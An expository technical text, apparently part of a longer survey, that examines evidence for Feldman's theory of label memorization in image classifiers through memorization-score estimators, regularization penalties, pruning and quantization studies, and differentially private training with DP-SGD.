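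Carlini and colleagues also tested whether atypical examples are useful for training. With only 5,000 training pictures, the least typical MNIST digits gave almost 99% test accuracy, while CIFAR-10 accuracy was highest, at 77%, with fairly typical pictures, starting at the 60th percentile. About a tenth of the 5,000 most atypical pictures were memorized exceptions, many of them misleading. With more than about 20,000 training pictures, however, atypical ones gave better CIFAR-10 networks than typical ones did. Networks trained only on typical pictures did very well on typical test pictures and lost accuracy almost entirely on atypical ones, so an average over the whole test set would understate that loss.

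### Larger models and other architectures

Feldman and Zhang used ResNet50, a standard image network, for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they repeated the CIFAR-100 measurements with three other networks, the sets of memorized examples and influential pairs overlapped heavily, with larger differences between networks whose accuracies were further apart. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-100, the memorization scores of two small transformers had nearly the same distribution as those of ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, the transformers' scores were slightly lower than those of a ResNet18. These similarities make it unlikely that the long tail is peculiar to one design, though the networks may still memorize different pictures.

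The effect of model size on memorization differed between datasets in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) applied the subsampling estimator to networks of different sizes, with 400 runs for each. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose as networks went from 8 layers to 20, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. The 20-layer network fitted almost every training label, so training accuracy had little room to improve in larger networks. Accuracy on left-out examples kept rising, which reduced the difference between the two accuracies and therefore the score. On ImageNet, the networks never reached full training accuracy, and the average score increased with size throughout.

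Most of the scores behind these averages were close to 0 or 1, and larger networks pushed more of them toward both ends. An average of 0.40 therefore combines many labels that networks memorize almost completely with many that they hardly memorize. Lukasik and colleagues inspected the pictures whose scores rose with network size and found that many were mislabeled or showed more than one object. Pictures whose scores fell were often difficult but correctly labeled. If this holds generally, larger networks can infer more of the valid rare cases from the rest of the data and would lose less accuracy if memorization were limited.

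According to the paper's abstract, larger models memorize most examples less than smaller ones do, but the paper's own counts for CIFAR-100 do not support this. If changes smaller than 0.1 are ignored, memorization scores fell steadily with model size for 10.5% of examples, rose and then fell for 18.7%, rose for 29.8% and stayed about the same for 39.5%. Some of these changes are probably noise, since an estimate from 400 runs can have a standard deviation of up to 0.055. The largest network in the CIFAR-100 comparison is also tiny by current standards.

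Other definitions of memorization give different results for network size. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) applied its own score to networks trained without labels and found that those with more parameters had a higher capacity to memorize. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on random labels or random pixels until they fitted every example. The number of times a network had to see each example could fall as the dataset grew, even though the examples had nothing in common. This suggests that networks do not store each label separately, but it does not show how much fitting the labels helps on new data.

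### What a high score means

When a network fits every training label, the first term of the memorization score is 1, so the score equals the probability that a network trained without the example gets it wrong. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues on these grounds that the score really measures generalization to an unseen example. The paper instead gives every training image an extra random label and tests whether a single added layer can learn to predict that label from the network's internal features. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's true labels, the layer predicted the random label correctly for about 70% of the images. The results showed no correlation with Feldman and Zhang's scores.

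High accuracy on the random labels shows that the network's features still distinguish individual pictures, including ordinary ones whose class it would have predicted anyway. This matters for privacy and for understanding how networks store information. In Feldman's theory, the accuracy lost by limiting memorization depends on how hard a label is to predict from the other data, which is what the memorization score measures.

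### Cheaper estimates

Thousands of training runs are still too many for most purposes, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Feldman and Zhang themselves tried training ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100, then keeping its internal features fixed and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but only 38 training examples had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The method also found 457 pairs with influences of at least 0.15, but most of the paired pictures did not look alike.

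The shortcut fails because the fixed features come from a network that had already trained on every example, including those later left out of a subset. In those features, a memorized picture lies close to others of its class, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without being trained on it. This also explains why the last-layer models had a test accuracy of 75.8%, above the 72.3% of networks trained entirely on the subsets. Measuring memorization by retraining a small part of a pretrained model could likewise miss whatever the model memorized during pretraining.

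Another option is to measure a small model and assume that a large one behaves similarly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the mix of training data had closely related effects on language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters. But that result is about whole data sources, and Lukasik and colleagues found that the memorization scores of individual images can change considerably with model size.

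Most recent methods instead look for signs of memorization in a single training run. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures how sharply the loss, the quantity that training reduces, curves around a picture. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up a picture's loss over all of training, because networks tend to learn highly memorized pictures late. This takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation that Feldman and Zhang's method needs. The table shows how well several measures correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores, for all training pictures and for the most memorized ones (5,000 in CIFAR-100 and 50,000 in ImageNet).

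| Measure | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, most memorized | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss added up over training | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Curvature of the loss | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Times the network forgot the label | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The best measure separates typical pictures from unusual ones fairly well but ranks the unusual ones poorly, and those matter most for rare subpopulations. Some of this weakness is inevitable because the most memorized pictures all have similar scores. Ravikumar and colleagues instead emphasize cosine similarity, which is 0.94 for the most memorized ImageNet pictures. This is a lenient test because any two lists of positive numbers with little variation have a high cosine similarity.

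Lukasik and colleagues warn that a measure can correlate strongly with memorization scores and still be misleading. Two older measures have this problem: their distributions lack the peaks near 0 and 1 that memorization scores have, and they do not show how memorization changes with model size. Ravikumar and colleagues report that their cumulative loss measure reproduces both peaks.

Newer methods need even less computation. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues track how strongly the loss responds to changes in each picture and stop training early. They report using up to 100,000 times less computation than Feldman and Zhang's method. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) need only one trained network. They add random noise to its internal signals and measure how much it takes for the network to give its original answer at most half the time.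 Highly memorized pictures in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tend to need less noise.

These measures are often used to find wrong labels, which puts rare examples at risk. Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1% of CIFAR-100's training pictures wrong labels and ranked all the pictures by cumulative loss. A randomly chosen mislabeled picture ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 98.9% of the time. Even at that high rate, with about 500 mislabeled pictures and 49,500 clean ones, a mislabeled picture has on average about 540 clean pictures ranked above it. Some of these may have been mislabeled in the original dataset. Others are probably valid pictures of unusual things, and a developer who deleted everything at the top of the list would lose them too.

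## Experiments with regularization and pruning

Regularization and pruning can lower accuracy both by preventing memorization and by destroying features that the network needs for typical images. Feldman predicted only the first effect, so an experiment tests the theory only if it separates the two.

### A penalty on identifying individual images

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker et al., 2026) presents the most direct intervention, which builds on the paper's measure of memorization. To measure memorization, an added output layer learns to predict a fixed random label for each training image. The layer can succeed only if the network's last internal features help to identify individual images.

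A penalty turns this measurement into a contest. The added layer keeps learning the random labels, while the rest of the network learns to classify the images and to make the added layer fail. If $p$ is the probability that the added layer gives to the correct random label, the network minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda \log(1-p),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero when the added layer can only guess and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. (The paper's own equation lacks the minus sign, which would reward the added layer's success.)

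In both main experiments, a strong enough penalty reduced random-label accuracy to chance, but the effect on test accuracy differed. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5% at the best setting, $\lambda$ = 10,000, while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy, and training accuracy stayed the same. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer and the CIFAR-100 network was an older convolutional design, but a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also lost accuracy, so the difference seems to come from the data.

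Becker and colleagues also ran a control on ImageNet in which they reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data. This leaves the added layer nothing stable to learn, so any change in accuracy must be a side effect of the penalty. Test accuracy did not rise, and it fell when the penalty was strong. The gain on ImageNet therefore seems to come from suppressing information about individual images, but a strong penalty also lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization.

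Both results differ from what Feldman's theory would suggest. On CIFAR-100, training error stayed the same and test error rose, so the average memorization score, which equals the gap between them, must have gone up. The network fitted as many labels as before, but with less benefit to test accuracy, so the loss of accuracy did not come from leaving labels unfitted. On ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, so label memorization fell, but test accuracy improved.

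The CIFAR-100 result is easier to explain if the network can fit a label without keeping the image identifiable in its last layer. In the ImageNet transformer, a penalty on the last of the 12 layers made the random labels easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network turns image-specific detail into class information earlier. The last layer could then represent a heron seen from below like any other heron, even if the network had to memorize its label. When they penalized all 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell in every layer, but test accuracy did not improve.

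The ImageNet result does not contradict Feldman's proof, which compares an algorithm with the best one possible. This transformer was far from the best and had plenty of room to gain from regularization, since its only data augmentation was mirror-image flips and its accuracy without the penalty was 67%. It probably also memorized some wrong labels. When Becker and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of the images, the penalty lowered training accuracy on those images, kept it high on the others and raised test accuracy substantially.

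### Classes with few examples

Becker and colleagues attribute the opposite results to how well the training data cover each class. If a class has many images, their shared features probably reflect what the class really looks like, and a network that relies on them does well on new images. If a class has only a few images, the shared features may be coincidental. For example, all the herons might happen to stand in front of reeds. A network then does better by also learning what is particular to each image, because a new heron may resemble one of them. Consistent with this explanation, the penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet only when the transformer trained on a large fraction of the dataset.

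ImageNet-LT allows a test within a single dataset, because some of its classes have far fewer training images than others. Under the penalty, the transformer did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose. We would expect this pattern if rare classes depend on memorization, but there are two reasons to doubt that lost memorization explains all of it.

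One is the strength of the penalty. Becker and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 100,000, ten times the best setting for ImageNet, and the control with reshuffled labels had shown that high strengths can do unrelated damage. The same strength gave the best test accuracy on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, so it does not ruin every network. But the ImageNet-LT experiment compares only networks with and without the penalty, so it does not show how much of the loss would remain after accounting for side effects.

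The other reason is that the penalty is larger for small classes even if the network memorizes nothing. Suppose each of the 20 images in a class has a different random label. An added layer given only an image's class can predict its random label correctly one time in 20. For a class of 1,000 images, it would be correct about one time in 1,000. The penalty per image is therefore about 50 times larger for the small class. The network can avoid this penalty most easily by no longer recognizing small classes.

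Feldman's theory would predict such a complete failure only if the images in these classes had almost nothing in common. Even under a limit of γ = 0.1, nine examples of a subpopulation can be enough for reliable predictions, so a class with 70 images should be partly learnable. The ImageNet-LT result therefore probably reflects a loss of both memorization and class features, in unknown proportions.

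### Ordinary regularizers

Standard regularizers also suppress memorization if they are strong enough. Becker and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain labels, lowered random-label accuracy. On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, strong weight decay brought both random-label accuracy and training accuracy on the wrong labels close to zero. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, left substantial memorization even at a high setting.

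Researchers first took such results as evidence that networks do not need to memorize. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, using six regularization methods at a range of strengths. Several of the methods made the networks much worse at fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on new images after training on true labels. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to fool the network.

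Other experiments in the paper supported the same conclusion. When Arpit and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones, accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then declined. The networks learned the common patterns first and the exceptions later. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks fit real data mainly by learning patterns rather than by brute-force memorization.

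Feldman interprets the same data differently, because nearly all the regularized networks still reached almost perfect training accuracy on the true labels, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. Their average memorization score must therefore have been above 0.2. The regularizers limited the networks' ability to memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, but left them enough capacity to memorize the smaller number of true labels that were hard to predict. The experiment therefore shows that networks can do without the ability to memorize everything, but not that they can do without memorization.

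Only two of the methods, hiding random parts of the input and adding random noise to it, left some true labels unfitted, with training accuracy of about 97%. With these two methods, the networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also worse on new images, which Feldman counts in favor of the theory. The support is weak because both methods also degrade the images. A network trained on heavily obscured images could do worse on ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to memorization.

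The decline in accuracy on partly random labels does not contradict Feldman either, because many of the wrong labels fall on typical images, where memorizing them can do harm. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits needed more capacity when some of the training inputs were pure noise. They suggested that the extra capacity let the networks fit the noise without disturbing what they had learned from real digits.

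### Unequal effects on classes

Average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with random cropping. They varied the smallest permitted crop from the whole image down to 8% of its area and averaged the results over 20 networks per setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

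Weight decay and dropout also helped some classes and hurt others. For each ImageNet class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a regularizer had raised accuracy. The table shows the share of classes for which they rejected this hypothesis with 95% confidence.

| Network | Random crops | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.5% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | not tested | 17.1% |
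| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.1% | 78.8% |
| Vision transformer | 1.0% | not tested |

The figure of 78.8% probably means that weight decay at this setting was bad for that network. The other weight decay figures are more interesting for Feldman's theory, because weight decay penalizes capacity without altering the images. But most ImageNet classes have about the same number of training images, so class size does not explain why some lose accuracy. Classes with more varied images might lose more, as the theory predicts, but Balestriero and colleagues did not identify what caused the weight decay results.

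Balestriero and colleagues did find a cause for the effects of cropping. Cropping gives some classes many training images that no longer show what the label names, which is a different problem from lost memorization. Standard networks could recognize some classes from 8% of a picture, while for others accuracy began to fall when about half the picture was missing. The damage can carry over to new tasks. When they reused the ImageNet features to identify species in iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes, stronger cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

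Some of the reported damage comes from ImageNet's scoring, which accepts only one label per picture, although many pictures contain several objects or fit more than one class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, the average accuracy loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The most striking example was barn spiders, which the networks classified best under the strongest cropping. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points.

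Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of the remaining damage to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to predict "car" for images of wheels, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. This explains why the classes that lost accuracy kept losing it even after Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from those classes. In this example, the remedy is to crop images of cars less, rather than images of wheels. Adjusting the crops for classes that the network predicted too often raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

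*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) likewise gives little reason to think that the losses follow rarity. In comparisons between pairs of networks, random crops lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but 17 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the comparisons. The paper found no pattern among these classes, which ranged from cassette players to palaces. Regularization can even help a minority. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, were least accurate on their weakest subgroup when trained without weight decay.

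### Pruning on ImageNet

Feldman also proposes that the theory explains the unequal effects of compression. Hooker, Courville and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of these effects in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They pruned networks gradually during training, removing the smallest weights first. They also quantized networks after training, which keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. To separate real effects from chance, they trained 30 networks for each setting.

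The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. A class counts as changed if its accuracy, relative to the overall average, differed significantly from that of the uncompressed networks. An image counts as changed if the most common prediction among the 30 networks was different. The test set has 50,000 images.

| Compression | Accuracy | Changed classes (of 1,000) | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
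| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smallest numbers in the table mean little. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as changed even if compression did nothing. With 16-bit storage, accuracy barely changed but 2,019 images still counted as changed, most of them probably because of random differences between groups of networks. Removing 70% or 90% of the weights had effects clearly larger than chance would explain. The effects were also concentrated, with the average loss among the changed classes much larger than the average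 gain.

Removing 90% of the weights from CIFAR-10 networks lowered accuracy only from 94.53% to 94.14% and significantly affected only two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights were still enough for this simpler task. This fits the idea that pruning does damage when a network has too little capacity left, but too little capacity could affect general features as well as memorized labels.

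### Which images pruning affects

Even the unpruned ImageNet networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the images whose predicted class changed at 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images, half of them from this group, without telling them which ones.

| Description | Unchanged images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
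| Label wrong or inadequate | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Several objects | 39.5% | 59.2% |
| Requires a fine distinction between classes | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise degraded | 14.4% | 13.7% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning impairs accuracy on the long tail of less frequent cases, but the test selects images whose predictions change easily, and these include ambiguous pictures as well as rare ones. Abstract pictures are infrequent, but they make up a small share of the changed images. The largest differences are for images that require fine distinctions or contain several objects, which need not be rare. For example, a photograph of a canoe and a paddle is ordinary, but an uncompressed network may give the two labels almost equal probability, so a small disturbance can change its prediction.

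Many of the 5,136 changes were also not new mistakes. Accuracy fell by 4 points, whereas it would have fallen by about 10 if every change had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Rescoring with several permitted labels per image greatly reduced the apparent damage from cropping, and it might do the same here because many of the changed images show several objects.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on digitally altered ImageNet test images. This gives better evidence about general features, because altering a picture of an ordinary dog does not make it a picture of a rare kind of dog. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3% on pictures with impulse noise, which corrupts random pixels, and from 69.5% to 64.1% on brightened pictures. The 17-point loss under impulse noise is about four times the loss on clean images. Heavy pruning evidently removes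 features that make recognition robust, and losing them could also lower accuracy on unusual pictures whose labels the network never had to memorize.

### Pruning and subgroups of faces

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) used CelebA because ImageNet has no labels for demographic groups. They trained ResNet-18 networks to predict whether a person's hair is blond. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing half the weights left overall accuracy at about 94.8%. Accuracy fell to 94.07% with 90% of the weights removed, 93.39% with 95% and 90.98% with 99%.

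The table compares errors, averaged over 10 networks, before and after removing 95% of the weights. "Older" means all faces without CelebA's "young" label.

| Group and type of error | Unpruned | Pruned | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all errors | 5.30% | 6.61% | 1.31 |
| Women, all errors | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 |
| Men, all errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 |
| Young people, all errors | 5.17% | 6.23% | 1.06 |
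| Older people, all errors | 5.73% | 7.78% | 2.05 |
| Blond women not recognized as blond | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 |
| Blond men not recognized as blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 |
| Other women wrongly called blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 |
| Other men wrongly called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 |

(The paper also has columns for young women and older women, but these repeat the figures for all young and all older people, apparently by mistake.)

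Hooker and colleagues emphasize the last two rows. The rate at which the networks wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5% of its original value, compared with 6.3% for women. The researchers connect this to the scarcity of blond men in the training data and conclude that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes". But these mistakes affect non-blond men, one of the largest groups in the dataset. The increase is also less than half a percentage point, and it looks large because the original rate was so low. Proportional measures caused the same problem in Feldman's numerical examples.

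The row for blond men shows errors on the rare group itself. Pruning raised these errors by less than it raised errors on blond women, both in percentage points and proportionally, possibly because the networks already failed to recognize most blond men and had less accuracy to lose. But correct predictions fell by 14% for blond men and about 10% for blond women, so whether pruning hurt the rarest group most depends on the measure.

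Age gives clearer support for the idea that pruning hurts smaller groups more. Older people are a minority in CelebA, and their error rose about twice as much as young people's, by 2.05 points compared with 1.06. The pattern is reversed for sex, where women are the majority but their error rose three times as much as men's.

Most of these results have a simpler explanation than lost memorization. About 85% of the training faces are not blond, so a network that detects features less reliably will tend to predict "not blond". Across all faces, the false negative rate for blond hair rose by 7.5 points, while the false positive rate rose by only 0.35. Women would then lose more accuracy than men simply because far more of them are blond. Distinguishing this from lost memorization would require memorization scores for the training faces, or at least the pruned networks' accuracy on the training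 faces with rare combinations of features. Neither pruning study reports either.

### Gentler compression

Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning on both datasets. On CelebA, 8-bit weights reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points and changed the most common prediction for about 400 test images, compared with 3,229 when pruning removed 90% of the weights. But 90% pruning leaves only a tenth of the weights, while storing 32-bit weights in 8 bits makes a network four times smaller, so these results do not prove that quantization is fairer for a given degree of compression. At 70% pruning, which is more comparable, the most common prediction changed for 990 CelebA images.

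Hooker and colleagues suggest having humans review the images on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree. This requires no demographic labels, and these images include a disproportionate share of faces with underrepresented attributes. They would also include many ambiguous images, so reviewers would still have to decide which disagreements reflect harm to a group.

Longer training may also help. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), another study of CelebA, used up to 100 passes through the data because longer training raised accuracy and lowered measures of bias. A pruned network that trains longer may fit more of the rare faces, which should help according to Feldman's theory, but it may also learn better features for all faces.

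## Experiments with differentially private training

Differentially private training limits memorization by design, unlike pruning and ordinary regularization. In many experiments with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, small groups lose more accuracy than large ones, as Feldman's theory suggests. But DP-SGD also makes ordinary patterns harder to learn, so reduced memorization isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

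### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, each step computes a gradient, the change in the weights that would alter the loss fastest, and averages it over a batch of examples. DP-SGD adds a cap and noise:

1. Draw a random batch of $b$ examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each example separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a cap $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
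4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $zC$ to the total for every weight.
5. Divide by $b$ and update the weights, using a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step.

As a formula, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Privacy requires both the cap and the noise. A single example's uncapped gradient could be too long for any fixed amount of noise to hide, and an attacker could still detect a capped gradient if no noise were added. The privacy loss accumulates over training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) approximates ε as proportional to $b\sqrt{T}/(zn)$ for $T$ steps and $n$ training examples. With the other terms fixed, more data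 therefore lowers ε and more steps raise it.

### Faces, tweets, animals and Reddit posts

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy losses comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They compared networks trained with and without differential privacy on several tasks, mostly with ε below 10.

One task was to classify faces by gender. The training set had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Two things weaken this comparison. The 5,000 test faces had the same proportions, so only about 83 were darker-skinned. With that few faces, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different photo collection, so the style of the photographs may have caused some of the network's errors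 on them.

In a second experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained networks to predict age from 60,000 faces, all from one collection rather than a mixture of sources, then measured accuracy on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin color. The private network tended to be less accurate on combinations with fewer faces. The combinations with relatively low accuracy under ordinary training lost the most accuracy.

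In the tweet experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. After two days of training, the private network still had not matched the ordinary one, so they made the task easier. They added an emoji to 90% of the tweets, using a different one for each combination of sentiment and dialect. Private networks with ε of 3.87 and 8.99 then learned the larger group almost perfectly, but on the smaller group they lost much more accuracy than the ordinary network did. Each minority emoji appeared in about 450 training tweets, compared with 27,000 for each majority emoji, so the result mainly shows that private training has trouble learning a rare signal and is weak evidence about dialect.

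The third dataset contained 60,000 wildlife photographs from iNaturalist in eight broad classes, from 20,574 birds to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private network almost matched the ordinary one on large classes and did much worse on the smaller ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both networks classified them well even though they were relatively rare.

The last task was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The network learned from weight updates produced by each user's copy of the model, and the private version clipped those updates to a maximum size and added noise. The private model used a narrower range of words than the ordinary one. It was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equally accurate for those with large vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with extremely small ones. Many users in the last group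 posted mainly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder. By the paper's formula, the noise was only about 1% of the maximum update size, so the privacy guarantee was very weak and clipping probably caused most of the difference between the two models.

### Clipping and noise on handwritten digits

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST's handwritten digits. They cut the number of training 8s from 5,851 to 500 and kept the other digits at roughly 6,000 each. They chose 8 because the ordinary network misclassified it most often, usually as 3 or 9. They trained a network with 431,000 weights for 60 passes through the data in batches of 256, with gradient norms capped at 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8. This gave ε = 6.23, a slight underestimate because the calculation assumed the original 60,000 images.

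Private training lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on 2s, a common digit, and from 97% to 77% on 8s. The researchers also trained networks with only one of the method's two additions, gradient clipping or noise.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Length of the average gradient for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
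| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then drops quickly |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | Reaches 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

If the two separate 4-point losses had simply added up, accuracy with both would have been 89%. Their interaction lowered accuracy by another 12 points, to 77%.

The gradient lengths help explain why. When a network gets an example badly wrong, the gradient is long, so a misclassified rare digit has extra influence in ordinary training. A batch of 256 contains about 28 twos but only 2.3 eights. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient length was about 12 for eights and below 3 for common digits, so the eights in a batch had a combined influence of about 2.3 × 12 = 28, compared with at most 28 × 3 = 84 for the twos. With a cap of 1, these totals are at most 2.3 and 28, which reduces the eights' influence from at least a third of the twos' to about a twelfth.

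Clipping alone still lets the network learn the 8s slowly, because no noise undoes its progress. Noise alone does little harm, because its size in any one direction, 0.8, is small compared with gradients longer than 20. After clipping, that noise is about a third of the most that the 8s can contribute, compared with 3% for the 2s. Because every weight receives noise, the total length of the noise is about $0.8 \times \sqrt{431{,}000} = 525$, twice the longest possible sum of the batch's 256 clipped gradients. The noise keeps disrupting the small adjustments that separate 8s from 3s and 9s, and the clipped gradients are too weak to restore them.

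Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, express both effects in one bound. For simplicity they treat gradients as single numbers and use a different kind of noise. If group $k$ has $b_k$ examples in a batch, the expected error in its average gradient is at most

$$\frac{1}{b_k}\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{i=1}^{b_k} \max(0,\, |g_i| - C)\right).$$

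The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. Lowering the cap reduces the noise but clips more from long gradients. For a small group, the first term is large because the noise is averaged over few examples, and the second is also large if the group's gradients are long.

Larger batches narrowed the gap between digits but raised ε, and longer training did not close the gap. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the private network could not learn the class at any ε below 10.

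### How much of the loss privacy requires

Feldman's theorem cannot account for the 20-point loss on 8s. With ten classes, his bound for private algorithms gives no information once ε exceeds 2.30. Even the stricter calculation given earlier requires an error of only 1.7% on singletons at ε = 6.23. Moreover, 500 images of one digit are not singletons. They mostly share a shape, so a private algorithm can learn what they have in common without violating its privacy guarantee, and can predict the label of any one 8 from the rest.

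The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues does not cover this case either. A broader version allows a limited error rate on subpopulations with more than a chosen number of examples, but the rare subpopulations they have in mind are much smaller than a class of 500. When they sorted the 160,000 training faces in CelebA by all 40 of its attributes, many combinations contained only one face.

A replication gives clearer evidence that the training method is responsible. Xu and colleagues used the same data, cap, noise and batch size, but a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Accuracy on 8s fell from 92.9% to 24.9%. They then raised the cap and increased the noise in proportion, which kept ε at 6.55.

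| Cap | Loss on "2" (points) | Loss on "8" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |

The privacy guarantee is the same in every row, so the difference between losing 68 points and losing 11 probably comes from the speed of training. When nearly all gradients exceed the cap, raising the cap increases signal and noise by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. With the lowest cap, training apparently ended before the network had learned the 8s. Scarcity still mattered, because when the training data included all 5,851 examples of 8s, private training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on 8s and 8.5 on 2s.

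In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025), choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing those of an ordinary network, but it did not reliably remove the disparity. A 2023 study had suggested that better settings would remove it. The 2025 experiments used tabular and image datasets, mostly at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings. Trying many settings on the private data also leaks information, which the stated ε usually does not account for.

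### Unusual examples and rare groups

A class of 500 similar digits poorly represents Feldman's long tail, where each rare case has its own label to memorize. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of DP-SGD comes closer because it defines the tail by how atypical an input is, regardless of its frequency. They reuse the model of class-specific noise from Xu and Chen's 2025 study. An input belongs to the tail if its noise strongly activates the neurons for its class in a network trained without privacy. A strangely drawn 8 can therefore be in the tail even if 8s are common.

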